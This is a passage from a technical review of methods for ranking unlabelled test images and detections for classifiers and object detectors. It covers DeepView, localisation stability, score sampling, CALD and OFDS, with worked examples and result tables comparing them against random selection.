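Li and colleagues tested DuFP on six image and text benchmarks, each with clean, corrupted and adversarial inputs. Among 24 methods, it ranked first in 14 of the 18 cases and second in the other four. Its average APFD was 4.6% to 32.3% higher than that of the leading earlier methods.

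*Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* instead uses the classifier's training history to find confident errors. In neural collapse, which many classifiers show late in training, images of the same class bunch together in the network's features and the classes spread out evenly. The method, NCIP, selects 30 checkpoints, which are copies of the classifier saved during training. It starts with the final checkpoint and adds others that differ as much as possible in how evenly their classes are spread.

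For each test image, NCIP measures how far the probabilities at these checkpoints differ from the final ones. The distance between two lists of probabilities is half the sum of their absolute differences. If the final classifier gives 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 and an earlier checkpoint gave 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the distance is 0.7. NCIP averages the distances over the checkpoints and combines the result with the margin, the gap between the two highest final probabilities:

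score = z(average distance) + z(1 − margin)

Here z puts the two parts on a common scale. DeepGini gives this image a score of 0.185 regardless of what happened during training, while NCIP can rank it higher because the classifier's answer changed.

The paper tested NCIP on 14 combinations of classifier and dataset. It measured performance with RAUC, which compares how quickly an ordering of the tests finds faults with how quickly a perfect ordering would. NCIP improved on competing methods by 1.5% to 16.6% over the whole list, and by 4.9% to 20.6% over the first 500 tests. Neural collapse may not explain the gain, because the method chooses from the last 90% of the checkpoints. If training lasts 100 epochs (passes through the training data), it can use a checkpoint from epoch 11. Ordinary disagreement between early and late versions of a classifier might work nearly as well.

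Both methods need more than the classifier's output. DuFP needs the training images and the network's internal features, while NCIP needs the saved checkpoints. A team testing a model from an outside supplier may have none of these.

### Why the scores do not transfer directly to detectors

Suppose a street photograph shows one car and one pedestrian. The detector finds the car, with class probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 for car, van and bus, but misses the pedestrian. DeepGini gives the car a score of 0.059. A second photograph contains only a van, which the detector finds and classifies correctly, with a probability of 0.5 for van and 0.3 and 0.2 for the other two classes. Its score is 0.62. Ranking by these scores puts the van photograph first, although the detector's only failure is the missed pedestrian in the other photograph.

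An image with several detections has several scores, which the tester has to combine to rank whole images. Suppose one image has a single detection scoring 0.62 and another has ten detections scoring 0.185 each. The crowded image ranks first by sum, with 1.85, but second by average or maximum. Summing tends to rank crowded images higher, and these also take the most work to label. None of the classifier methods includes a rule for combining scores, since a classifier gives only one answer per image.

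A detector can also be certain of the class and still put the box in the wrong place. If the car's box is half a width too far to the side, the detection fails at the usual IoU threshold of 0.5. The class probabilities may be the same as for a perfect box, and DeepGini's score would then still be 0.059. Rahman and Eisty acknowledge that their own method has a related limit, because models that predict quantities have no direct equivalent of class probabilities. Box coordinates are such quantities. DeepView deals with this problem by scoring the box as well as the class.

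These gaps matter because, in tests by Bolya and colleagues, wrong classes reduced Mask R-CNN's accuracy less than either misplaced boxes or missed objects did. Uncertainty about the class might still help to find some misplaced boxes if both errors tend to occur on difficult objects, but the score does not measure the box's position.

The missed pedestrian is the hardest case because there is no detection to score. Sometimes the detector produced a box but discarded it because its confidence was below the threshold. A tester could recover that box by lowering the threshold, but would then have many more false detections to rank. If the detector produced no box at all, DeepGini has no probabilities to use, and DuFP has no predicted class whose density it could check. The loss used in *RobOT* could capture the miss, but only after someone had labelled the pedestrian.

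Two of the ideas might be easier to adapt. TestRank compares whole images, so it could in principle rank the street photograph higher because the detector missed pedestrians in similar scenes, though the tester would first have to decide which images count as failures. Comparing checkpoints could reveal a pedestrian that an earlier version of the detector found and the final one missed. That would require matching boxes between versions, and it would not reveal a pedestrian that every version missed.

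## Scoring each detection by its class and its box

*Prioritizing Testing Instances to Enhance the Robustness of Object Detection Systems* describes DeepView, a tool developed by Weng, Feng, Yin and Liu. DeepView splits a detector's output into single detections and gives each one separate scores for how well the detector classified and located the object. Testers use these scores to pick out detections that are likely to be errors from a large unlabelled set. Because each detection is ranked separately, six detections from one street photograph may end up far apart in the ranking.

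The developers tested DeepView on two kinds of detector and two common datasets. They cite versions of Faster R-CNN and SSD, along with PASCAL VOC and COCO, so the tests probably covered a two-stage and a one-stage detector on those two benchmarks. According to the paper's abstract, DeepView outperformed existing prioritisation methods in effectiveness and diversity, and using it improved the detectors' accuracy and robustness. The first result would mean less if the existing methods were designed for classifiers, because such methods ignore the box and would be fairly easy to beat. The improvement in the detectors would be evidence for the ranking only if the same number of randomly chosen detections had helped less.

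The same four researchers and two others returned to test prioritisation for detectors in a journal paper, *Seeing the invisible* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2024).

### Judging a box without its label

A confident detection can have a poor box. One reason, given in *MRDet* (2020), which presents a detector for aerial photographs, is that non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident box, which may not fit best. Well-placed boxes can also have low confidence. In *Fully Test-time Adaptation for Object Detection*, Ruan and Tang adapted detectors to unfamiliar images by training them on the detectors' own detections. They faced a related problem, because many of those detections were unreliable as labels. Filtering them with two IoU-based indicators as well as confidence brought substantial gains on five datasets.

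The obvious measure of a box's accuracy is its IoU with the object's labelled box, but an unlabelled image has no such box. *Localization-Aware Active Learning for Object Detection* (Kao, Sen and colleagues, 2018) proposed two substitutes, which compare the detection with other boxes from the same detector. They were designed for active learning, which chooses unlabelled images for people to label so that retraining on them improves the model as much as possible. The DeepView paper cites this work, although DeepView's formulas may differ.

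The first substitute, localisation tightness, applies to two-stage detectors. It is the overlap between the region R that the first stage proposes and the final box B:

T(B) = IoU(B, R)

Kao and colleagues reason that if a proposal already fits its object, it needs no adjustment, so a large adjustment suggests that the detector had trouble locating the object. But a large adjustment may also mean that the detector successfully corrected a bad proposal. When they compared tightness with the true overlap on labelled images, it was most accurate as an estimate where the proposal and the final box nearly coincided, and could be far off elsewhere. High tightness is therefore fairly good evidence that a box is well placed, but low tightness is only weak evidence that a box is badly placed.

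Localisation stability works with any detector, because it needs only the final boxes. The steps are:

1. Run the detector on the original image and keep its boxes as references.
2. Make six copies with increasing amounts of random noise. The standard deviation of the noise runs from 8 to 48 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.
3. Run the detector on each copy and find the box that overlaps each reference box most.
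4. Average the overlaps for each reference box.

With N noisy copies, and Cₙ(B) as the box in copy n that best matches B, the formula is

S(B) = [IoU(B, C₁(B)) + … + IoU(B, C_N(B))] / N

A value near 1 means that the box hardly moves. The box may still be wrong, since a detector could draw the same wrong box every time, for instance around a cyclist's body without the bicycle. A small object can also get a low value when its box was correct in the original image, because noise may displace the box.

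Stability is also slow to compute. One pass of Faster R-CNN took 137 milliseconds per image in these experiments, so scoring 100,000 images would take about 4 hours with one pass each and about 27 hours with seven. *Distance to Class Prototypes* (2026) calls repeated random passes impractical when the unlabelled pool is orders of magnitude larger than the labelled set and keeps growing. Tightness adds almost no running time because a two-stage detector already computes both boxes.

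### Combining the two scores

For the class, Kao and colleagues use a simpler measure than DeepGini. If P is the probability of the most likely class, the uncertainty is 1 − P. They rank whole images, but for an image with a single detection their two combined scores reduce to

stability score = (1 − P) − S

tightness score = |P + T − 1|

Annotators start with the highest stability scores or the lowest tightness scores. The tightness score is meant to find disagreement between the class and the box. It is close to zero when the detector is sure of the class but the box is loose, or when the box is tight but the detector is unsure of the class.

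The four detections below are invented examples. To make the scores easy to compare, tightness and stability have the same value for each detection.

| Detection | Class probability | Tightness and stability | Class uncertainty only | Class and stability | Class and tightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.03 (4th) | −0.37 (2nd) | 0.37 (1st) |
| Van | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 (2nd) | −0.40 (3rd) | 0.40 (2nd) |
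| Bus | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 (3rd) | −0.80 (4th) | 0.80 (4th) |
| Bicycle | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.65 (1st) | 0.50 (1st) | 0.50 (3rd) |

The detector gives the car a confident class but an unstable box, and the van an uncertain class but a stable box. Ranking by class uncertainty alone puts the car last, behind a bus whose class and box both look right. Both combined scores move the car ahead of the van.

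The car's lead is narrow, and in the stability score the van would come first if stability had a weight below about 0.94. Kao and colleagues gave the class and the box equal weight in all their experiments. A tester who cares more about misplaced boxes than wrong names, or the reverse, would have to choose the weight accordingly.

The bicycle's class and box are both doubtful, so it is probably the most likely error of the four. The stability score ranks it first, but the tightness score ranks it third because the doubt is not limited to just the class or just the box. This is a drawback for anyone looking for failures. The tightness score does, however, give top priority to detections with middling values for both, such as 0.5 and 0.5.

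### How much the box score adds

Kao and colleagues tested their scores by retraining Faster R-CNN on the images each one selected. They started with 500 labelled images from PASCAL VOC, added 200 in each round and trained a new detector every time. These are the mAP values after three rounds, with 1,100 labelled images, averaged over five runs:

| Selection method | PASCAL VOC 2012 | PASCAL VOC 2007 |
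|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.9 | 57.3 |
| Class uncertainty only | 54.0 | 57.8 |
| Stability only | 53.7 | 58.5 |
| Class and tightness | 54.7 | 58.6 |
| Class and stability | 55.3 | 59.4 |
| Class, tightness and stability | 54.5 | 59.0 |

Adding stability to class uncertainty raised mAP by 1.3 points on one dataset and 1.6 on the other. The paper's abstract gives relative improvements of 96.5% and 81.9%, but these compare how much labelling each method saved, not detector accuracy. Tightness alone did not help. It tended to select images of tiny objects, such as distant aeroplanes and birds, from classes that the detector already handled well.

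Most of the gain came from classes on which the detector performed poorly. On the 2012 data, five classes (boat, bottle, chair, table and plant) had an AP below 40 after random selection. Adding stability to class uncertainty raised their AP by an average of 3.95 points, compared with 0.38 for the other 15 classes. With class uncertainty alone, AP for those five classes was slightly lower than with random selection.

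The advantage was smaller on COCO, which has four times as many classes. Class uncertainty alone did no better than random selection there, and combining it with stability reduced the number of labelled images needed for the same accuracy by only 5%. With the one-stage detector SSD on PASCAL VOC 2007, the combination saved 12% to 22% of the images over part of the experiment, while class uncertainty saved 6% to 15%. *Deep Active Learning* (2024) also found modest gains when it applied selection methods designed for classifiers to SSD. Selection by entropy ended about one point or more above random selection, and two other uncertainty measures barely beat random selection. The paper advises readers to expect less improvement than in classification.

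The images that each method chose are better evidence for scoring the box separately. In the first round on the 2012 data, class uncertainty and stability each selected 200 images, and only 2.7% of these were the same. Random selection had a larger overlap with the various methods, between 3.5% and 5.0%. Class uncertainty therefore did not predict which images had unstable boxes, so a class score alone is unlikely to find most misplaced boxes.

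Some of this difference may come from how Kao and colleagues turned detection scores into image scores. For class uncertainty, they used the score of the most uncertain detection in the image, and for stability they used an average weighted by class probability. The choice of rule matters, because when they applied two different rules to the same tightness scores, the selections had only 17.9% of their images in common. DeepView ranks single detections, so it does not need such a rule.

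All these results concern how useful images are for training. Kao and colleagues did not report how many of the top-ranked detections were wrong, which a tester would want to know. An unstable box might belong to an unusual object that is useful for training even though the detector located it correctly.

### What an annotator saves

Labelling single detections saves time because the annotator can skip the rest of the image. Kao and colleagues cite earlier measurements of about 20 seconds to draw a box from scratch and 2 seconds to check whether an existing box is tight. Suppose a photograph has seven objects, close to the average for COCO, and the detector has found all of them but misplaced one box. The cost depends on how the annotator works:

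| Annotator's task | Time |
|---|---|
| Draw all seven boxes from scratch | 140 seconds |
| Check all seven detections and redraw one | 34 seconds |
| Check only the suspicious detection and redraw it | 22 seconds |

Labelling a single detection is more than six times as fast as drawing everything in the image, but most of that saving comes from correcting the detector's boxes instead of drawing new ones. An annotator can also correct the boxes for a whole image, and compared with that, labelling a single detection saves 12 seconds. The saving would be larger in a crowded scene and close to nothing in a photograph with one object. These times also leave out opening the image and understanding the scene, which an annotator has to do even for a single detection. If the ranking scatters an image's detections across the list, the annotator may have to open the same image several times.

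A ranking of detections can still find more failures in the same labelling time, because the annotator sees suspicious detections from more images. In an hour, at the times above, the annotator could fully correct about 105 such images or check and redraw about 160 single detections. With a perfect ranking, checking single detections would reveal about 160 misplaced boxes, while correcting whole images would reveal about 105. With a poor ranking, many of the checked detections would be correct. Each would take only 2 seconds to check, but the annotator would learn little from opening those images.

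These partial labels are less useful than complete ones. An evaluator can't compute mAP from images in which someone has checked only one detection, because recall depends on knowing all the objects. Retraining on these images is also risky, because detectors normally learn to treat every unlabelled part of a training image as background. If a photograph has a new label for its car but none for its pedestrian, training on it may teach the detector to ignore pedestrians. A team could keep the detector's other boxes as provisional labels, but any object the detector missed would still be unlabelled.

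### Objects without a detection

Adding a box score does not help with the missed pedestrian in the earlier street photograph, who still has no entry in the ranking. If the car's box is stable and its class is nearly certain, the car ranks low and the annotator may never open the photograph. The stability formula for a whole image is an average over the detections, so it gives no value when the detector returns no boxes.

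Ranking detections can still help annotators find some objects that the detector located badly, mislabelled or missed. If a box covers only a third of a pedestrian, or covers the whole pedestrian but has the label "cyclist", the detection can still be ranked, and correcting it recovers the object. An annotator might also notice a missed pedestrian while checking a car in the same photograph, but only if the car ranks high enough to be checked and the annotator looks beyond its box.

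The detector might contain other traces of a missed object. *What's in the Black Box?* identifies five ways Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet miss objects, each involving the failure of a specific component. If the failure happens late, an earlier component may already have proposed a region around the pedestrian. A tester could add rejected regions to the ranking, although most of them would be background.

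The noisy copies used to measure stability could also help find objects that the detector missed in the original image. Kao and colleagues match every box to a reference from that image, so a box that appears only in the noisy copies does not affect the score. A tester could keep these unmatched boxes. If the detector finds a pedestrian in three of the six copies but not in the original, it may well have missed a real one. But noise can also produce false detections, and this check would not find a pedestrian that the detector misses in every copy.

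Someone has to look at the whole image to find those objects. *Query-based Hard-Image Retrieval for Object Detection at Test Time* (2022) therefore searches for images on which a detector is likely to do badly, and treats a missed pedestrian close to the vehicle as more urgent than a missed car in the distance.

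## Choosing whole images by the errors expected in them

Before ranking whole images, a tester has to decide which errors count and how much. In an example from *Query-based Hard-Image Retrieval for Object Detection at Test Time*, by Ayers, Sadeghi and colleagues, a detector mislabels a wildebeest in the foreground and misses some birds in the background. Either error could make the image hard, depending on what the detector is for. Testers therefore write their own definition of hardness, called a query, and the method ranks unlabelled images by the query's expected value.

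### Queries and sampled labels

A query scores an image by its false detections, its missed objects or both. Ayers and colleagues tested three ways of calculating the score, making nine queries in total. The simplest counts the errors. Another weights each error by the share of the image that its box covers. The third adds up the overlap between correct detections and the boxes of the errors, as a rough sign that objects are hiding one another.

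An object's size in the image is a rough substitute for its distance. In the size-weighted query, a missed pedestrian whose box covers 8% of the image counts 80 times as much as a missed car whose box covers 0.1%. A tester could also write a query that counts only pedestrians, though none of the nine queries does.

Computing a query exactly requires labels. The method, score sampling, uses guessed labels instead:

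1. Run the detector and keep nearly all its boxes, including those with scores too low to report.
2. Treat each box's score as the probability that the box is correct.
3. Draw a possible set of labels by including each box with that probability, independently of the others.
4. Compare the reported detections with this set as if it were the true labels, and compute the query.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times and average the results.

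Suppose a detector reports three detections with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 of being correct. The expected number of false detections is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.7, or 1.2. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three are correct is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3, or about 16%, so the chance of at least one false detection is about 84%. A tester could work out these figures without sampling, which is more useful for queries that depend on several boxes at once, such as the one based on overlap.

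The estimate of missed objects comes from boxes that the detector produced but did not report. Suppose the image has a fourth box with a score of 0.04, and the detector reports only boxes scoring above 0.05, the threshold in these experiments. The fourth box will appear in about 4% of the sampled label sets, and each time it will count as a missed object because no reported detection matches it. The expected number of missed objects is therefore 0.04. With a threshold of 0.5, the box with a score of 0.3 would also go unreported, and the image would have 0.5 expected false detections and 0.34 expected missed objects.

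Ten samples give only a rough estimate for such weak boxes. The fourth box has about a one in three chance of appearing in at least one of the ten. But Ayers and colleagues found that, for most queries, ranking quality over a whole dataset levelled off at about ten samples.

Score sampling misses some kinds of failure. If the detector produces no box for a pedestrian, the pedestrian will not appear in any sampled set. A confident false detection will appear in nearly every set and look correct. The sampled labels also reuse the detector's own boxes, so a misplaced box always matches its sampled label exactly and adds to the expected errors only if its score is low.

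### How well the estimates rank images

Ayers and colleagues tested RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN on COCO, and Mask R-CNN and Cascade Mask R-CNN on nuImages, a set of driving images. They merged the nuImages classes into pedestrians and vehicles. They compared score sampling with two general measures of uncertainty, entropy and Dempster–Shafer uncertainty, each summed over all the detections in an image. Dempster–Shafer uncertainty is high when the detector's raw outputs are low for every class.

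They scored each ranking by normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which divides each image's true hardness by log₂(position + 1), adds up the results, and divides that sum by the sum for a perfect order. If three images have hardnesses of 3, 1 and 0, swapping the first two gives an nDCG of 0.80. Even the worst order gives 0.59, so a poor ranking can still score fairly high.

| Query | COCO, entropy | COCO, sampling | nuImages, entropy | nuImages, sampling |
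|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of false detections | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Number of missed objects | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| False detections by size | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Missed objects by size | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| False detections by overlap | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Missed objects by overlap | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The COCO figures are for Faster R-CNN and the nuImages figures for Mask R-CNN. To two decimal places, score sampling matched or beat both other methods on all nine queries with all four detectors. But it was no better than entropy at finding images with many missed objects. Summed entropy favours crowded images, which tend to have more errors of every kind.

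Score sampling had its largest advantage on the size-weighted queries. For size-weighted errors of both kinds on COCO, entropy had an nDCG of 0.81 with Faster R-CNN, but ranking by entropy found the hard images barely faster than a random order would have. Some of score sampling's advantage comes from the choice of comparison, because neither of the other methods uses box size. A fairer comparison would have weighted each detection's entropy by its box area, but Ayers and colleagues did not test this.

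In most score ranges, the detectors' scores overstated how often their detections were correct. The ranking still worked, probably because higher-scoring detections were more often correct. Ayers and colleagues left the effects of calibration and of unfamiliar images to future work. A detector that gives high scores to incorrect detections in fog or snow could undermine the method.

Faulty labels also affect the results. Images that ranked high for false detections included shelves of books and rows of parked cars. COCO's labels for such groups are inconsistent, so some of the detections counted as false may be correct.

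### Weighting errors by their effect on accuracy

The images with the most errors may not be the best ones for retraining. Some errors barely affect mAP, and some difficult images are duplicates or have poor labels. Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida (2026), in *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors*, choose images by the types of error they are likely to contain and how much each type lowers average precision (AP). DeepView ranks single detections, but this method adds the expected errors up over a whole image:

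1. For each detection, collect features from the detector's internal layers, along with its class outputs and the position and size of its box.
2. Use these to estimate the probabilities of six outcomes: a correct detection, a wrong class, a misplaced box, both of these errors together, a duplicate, or a false detection on background.
3. Multiply the probability of each error by a weight for its type and add up the results over the image.
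4. Lower the score if the evidence is thin or the sum unstable, and divide it by an estimate of the labelling effort.
5. Draw a random batch of images and replace some of them with similar images that have clearly higher scores. At most half the batch can change.

The weight of an error type t is

w_t = ΔAP_t / (N_t + 1)

where ΔAP_t is the rise in AP from correcting all errors of that type and N_t is the number of such errors. Suppose correcting 200 wrong classes would raise AP by 0.02 (on a scale of 0 to 1), and correcting 5,000 false detections on background would raise it by 0.05. One wrong class then has a weight of about 0.0001, ten times that of one false detection. Before the adjustments in step 4, an image with one expected wrong class would rank above an image with five expected false detections.

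The weights measure how serious each error is now, not whether retraining would fix it. *Performance-guided Reinforced Active Learning for Object Detection* (Liang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this more directly by training a selection program with the improvement in mAP as its reward. The paper reports that this method performed best among those compared on PASCAL VOC and COCO.

Nakaya and colleagues tested their method with YOLOv8n, a small one-stage detector, on COCO and on BDD100K, a set of driving images. Every experiment started with labels for 5% of the candidate images and added another 5% in each of four rounds. The five rival selection methods were:

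- random choice
- entropy, averaged over each image's detections
- rarity, which picks images whose internal features are furthest from those of the images already labelled
- external coverage, which spreads the selection over features from a separate network
- an adaptation of BADGE, a method that combines uncertainty with variety

The table gives the average mAP between 5% and 25% labelled. Runs 1 and 2 used different random seeds, and the last column repeats the first BDD100K run with 40 passes through the training data in every round.

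| Selection | BDD100K, run 1 | BDD100K, run 2 | COCO, run 1 | COCO, run 2 | BDD100K, longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.31 | 13.18 | 15.96 | 15.54 | 18.11 |
| Entropy | 12.81 | 12.30 | 15.48 | 14.89 | 17.19 |
| Rarity | 12.88 | 12.13 | 15.23 | 14.85 | 18.11 |
| External coverage | 13.83 | 13.71 | 14.71 | 14.35 | 18.67 |
| BADGE adaptation | 12.80 | 12.74 | 15.66 | 15.34 | 17.78 |
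| Expected errors | 13.93 | 13.25 | 15.84 | 15.74 | 18.87 |

Selection by expected errors came first or second in every column, but its advantage over random choice was small. In the four shorter experiments, it was 0.62 and 0.07 points ahead on BDD100K, while on COCO it was 0.12 points behind in one experiment and 0.19 ahead in the other. With longer training on BDD100K, it was 0.77 points ahead.

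The larger leads over entropy, rarity and BADGE are less impressive because random choice also beat all three in the four shorter experiments. The new method starts from a random batch, so it probably shares some of that advantage. A random batch also contains ordinary images, which may help keep the detector from forgetting what it has learned. On COCO, the method replaced 4% to 6% of each batch, so its selection was about 95% random. On BDD100K, it replaced close to the allowed maximum of half the batch.

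### More errors did not mean better training data

In a further experiment that gives a fairer comparison with rarity, Nakaya and colleagues gave four criteria the same starting model, replacement rules and training, and added one batch to raise the labelled share from 10% to 15%. Selection by expected errors scored 0.31 points higher than rarity on BDD100K and 0.63 points higher on COCO. Yet the images chosen by rarity contained more errors, averaging 86.4 each on BDD100K, compared with 83.2 for those chosen by expected errors.

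So collecting more errors does not by itself explain the gain in accuracy, which fits what Wang and colleagues found with classifiers. But the evidence from detectors is limited to one batch per dataset, and on COCO the difference in errors was tiny (86.4 against 86.1). The counts probably also include many very weak boxes, most of which a tester would never see as failures, because the method considers up to 100 detections per image with confidence as low as 0.001.

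The same experiment casts doubt on the role of the internal features. They had helped identify errors in 15 of 16 tests, mainly duplicates, misplaced boxes and false detections on background. But on BDD100K, mAP after retraining was 0.02 points higher without them, and 0.10 points higher when they were shuffled between detections. Estimating errors from the detector's ordinary outputs might therefore work about as well.

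Nakaya and colleagues acknowledge that two pairs of seeds are too few to show how much the results would vary. They trained each combination once, and their confidence intervals account only for the choice of evaluation images. In a smaller test with Faster R-CNN, their method came last of three on BDD100K and first on COCO. The method also leaves missed objects out of its score, although these were the errors that reduced detection performance most in Bolya and colleagues' tests.

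The budget in this comparison also excludes the 1,500 extra labelled images that the method needs to estimate and check the error probabilities. That is nearly half of one BDD100K batch, which has about 3,370 images. Random choice might make up its smaller deficits if it were given the same number of extra training images. Two of the three researchers work for Adansons, a company that sells commercial licences for the code.

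All the detectors in these experiments were weak, partly because training was short. Nakaya and colleagues cite evidence that typical images help an immature model most and that unusual ones become more useful later. Their results may therefore not carry over to a detector already in use.

### Near-duplicates and variety

Ranking images by expected error can waste a labelling budget on near-copies of one failure. Suppose a street camera takes ten pictures a second and a detector mistakes a parked lorry for a bus. Five seconds of video give 50 nearly identical images with similar scores. If these images rank highest, they use up half of a budget of 100 images. Labelling the first one reveals the failure, and the other 49 add little for testing or retraining.

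The same thing can happen within one image. Wu, Chen and Huang (2022), in *Entropy-based Active Learning for Object Detection with Progressive Diversity Constraint*, start with an entropy score for each detection, based on its confidence p:

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Adding these scores up favours images with many similar objects. An image with ten sheep, each detected with a confidence of 0.3, totals 6.1, while a second image with a bus, a dog and a chair, each at 0.5, totals 2.1. Wu and colleagues therefore take the most uncertain detection first, remove other detections of that class with similar features, and repeat. If all ten sheep have similar features, the first image's total falls to 0.6 and the second image ranks higher. Ordinary non-maximum suppression would keep all ten sheep, because it removes only overlapping boxes.

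To compare images, Wu and colleagues average the features of each class in an image, giving more weight to uncertain detections. They go down the entropy ranking and skip an image if its classes all closely resemble those in images already selected. They also reserve places for images with classes that are scarce in the labelled set. Comparing these averages takes much less computation than comparing every pair of detections.

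Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency-based Active Learning for Object Detection*, use changes to the image instead of entropy. Their method, CALD, resembles Kao and colleagues' stability score but covers the class as well as the box. It compares each detection with its match in altered copies of the image, such as a mirror image, and scores their consistency as

m = IoU + ½(s + s′)(1 − JS)

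Here s and s′ are the two confidences, and JS measures how much the class probabilities differ, with 0 meaning that they are identical.

CALD looks for detections whose consistency m is close to 1.3, for example with an IoU of 0.7, confidences of 0.7 and 0.5, and the same class probabilities. A value near the maximum of 2 means that the detector handles the change well. The least consistent detections are not always the most useful either. If a weak "television" box matches an unrelated "car" box in the copy, m is close to 0, although the detector may have found the dog in the picture correctly both times. From a shortlist of images with detections close to 1.3, CALD picks those whose mix of classes differs most from the labelled set.

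With Faster R-CNN, Yu and colleagues report average gains over random choice of 2.9 mAP points on PASCAL VOC 2007, 2.8 on PASCAL VOC 2012 and 0.8 on COCO. They also found that methods designed for classifiers lost much of their advantage when applied to detectors. One of these, VAAL, improved on random choice by about 6% in each of two rounds of classification, but by only 2.3% and then 0.0% in detection.

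### Covering the classes instead of the errors

Popp, Metzen and colleagues (2024), in *Single-Pass Object-Focused Data Selection*, choose images without looking at the detector's errors at all. Their method, Object-Focused Data Selection (OFDS), picks every image before training begins. It tries to include varied examples of each class, starting with the rarest:

1. Grounding DINO, the open-vocabulary detector, searches the unlabelled images for the named classes, with a threshold strict enough to keep false detections rare.
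2. SAM 2, a large pretrained model for outlining objects, supplies features for each object found.
3. For each class in turn, the method groups similar objects into clusters. From each cluster that contains no object from an image already selected, it picks the most central object.
4. Annotators label every object of the target classes in the selected images.

Labelling whole images in step 4 prevents unlabelled objects from counting as background during training. OFDS sets its budget in boxes and divides the boxes left evenly among the remaining classes. With 6,000 boxes, 20 classes and about three objects per image, the first class gets 6,000 / (20 × 3), or 100 images.

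Popp and colleagues compared OFDS with random selection and seven other methods. The mAP values are for Faster R-CNN after training on about 10% of the boxes. To make the uneven version of PASCAL VOC, they removed between 50% and 99% of the objects in six classes.

| Selection | PASCAL VOC | PASCAL VOC, uneven | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 61.5 | 48.2 | 26.5 |
| FreeSel | 62.6 | 49.9 | 28.4 |
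| K-Centers | 53.1 | 45.8 | 28.2 |
| Prototypes | 47.4 | 31.6 | 25.7 |
| UP-DP | 54.2 | 49.4 | 25.0 |
| HaCON | 61.4 | 47.5 | 26.4 |
| Text search | 60.0 | 51.0 | 26.0 |
| ELFS | 62.7 | 49.5 | 26.9 |
| OFDS | 63.6 | 54.9 | 29.4 |

OFDS had its largest lead over random selection where some classes were rare. With 5% of the boxes in the uneven set, it scored 49.6, compared with 41.6 for random selection. This difference is unlikely to be luck, since it was larger than the variation Popp and colleagues found when they repeated the random selection three times. On the full PASCAL VOC set, whose creators had already balanced the classes by hand, OFDS led by 2.1 points with 10% of the boxes and by 0.5 points with 50%.

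Most of the gain seems to come from balancing the classes. When Popp and colleagues replaced the clusters with a random choice of objects within each class, performance fell only slightly. PASCAL VOC has few near-duplicates to remove, so they added duplicates equal to 20% of the images. The clusters helped more in that test, which is closer to using images collected from the web. Popp and colleagues cite findings that up to 30% of the images in such collections can be exact or near copies.

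OFDS looks for objects because a text search for images that match a class name can return images without the object. When Popp and colleagues searched Cityscapes for trains this way, some of the top results were streets with tram tracks and no train, although the set contains 171 labelled trains.

OFDS also does not need a trained detector, which makes it useful for choosing the first images in active learning. On the uneven set, starting with its selection instead of a random one improved PPAL, an active learning method for detectors, throughout the experiment. But the selection does not depend on the detector's failures, so a common class that the detector handles badly in fog would get no extra images.

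### Random choice as a comparison

Popp and colleagues conclude that earlier methods that make the whole selection before training do not reliably beat random choice. This is clear for K-Centers, Prototypes and UP-DP, which scored between 7 and 14 points below random choice on the full PASCAL VOC set with 10% of the boxes. FreeSel did better than the conclusion suggests. It scored higher than random choice in 21 of the 25 combinations of dataset and budget in the detection experiments, though often by very little.

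The finding does not directly concern active learning, which selects images repeatedly as the detector improves. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2025) later compared several active learning methods on PASCAL VOC in *Box-Level Class-Balanced Sampling for Active Object Detection*, measuring the budget in boxes instead of images. With Faster R-CNN, neither CALD nor the method of Wu and colleagues beat random choice.

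Whether labelling effort is measured in images or boxes could explain much of the difference from CALD's original results. Suppose a method picks images with six objects each, while random images have three. Labelling 1,000 images then takes 6,000 boxes with the method and 3,000 with random choice. Comparing them at equal numbers of images makes the method look better because its detector trains on twice as many labelled objects. At equal numbers of boxes, random choice would get 2,000 images.

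*Enhancing Active Learning Performance with Initial Data Selection Based on Foundation Models* (2026) makes a similar adjustment in one comparison, starting the random baseline with 15 images instead of 50 so that its number of labelled objects is closer to a rival method's.

Liao and colleagues also tested their own method, which selects single detections and favours rare classes. At a budget of 3,000 boxes, it beat the next best method by 2.8 mAP points with RetinaNet and 0.9 with Faster R-CNN. But favouring rare classes added only 0.5 to 0.7 points. Using the detector's less confident detections as provisional labels, with a lower weight in training, added up to 3.8 points. Much of the improvement therefore came from how they trained on partly labelled images, and the same training could also help when boxes are selected at random.

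Later evidence on random choice is mixed. *Deep Active Learning* combined selection with training on unlabelled images, which already improves accuracy considerably. In classification, choosing images by entropy or by inconsistent predictions still did considerably better than random choice. In experiments by Nakaya and colleagues, external coverage beat random choice in both shorter runs on the driving images of BDD100K, but lost by more than a point in both runs on the everyday photographs of COCO.

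A single random selection is also a poor baseline, because its result depends partly on luck. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review of methods for selecting ecological data, cites evidence that published results for random sampling differ by up to 13% even with the same dataset and settings. It calls repeated random baselines the minimum standard for showing that a gain comes from the selection. By that standard, small leads such as the 0.07 points on BDD100K are not evidence that a method works.

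Repeating these experiments takes a lot of computing time because each selection requires a newly trained detector. In *Streamlining the Development of Active Learning Methods in Real-World Object Detection*, Kassem Sbeyti, Klein and colleagues (2025) propose a way to rule out weak methods before any training. Their measure, object-based set similarity, compares the objects in a selected set with those in the images where the detector will work. It saves computing time but still requires labelled cut-outs of the objects.

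## Generating test images that make a detector fail

Ranking can only find failures on images already in the unlabelled pool. If no photograph in the pool shows a suitcase beside a parked car, ranking won't reveal how the detector handles that scene. Testers can instead make new images by pasting an object into a real photograph or altering a small part of it. In this form of metamorphic testing, the change should not affect the correct answer for the rest of the image, so if the detector's answer there changes, it has probably made a mistake.

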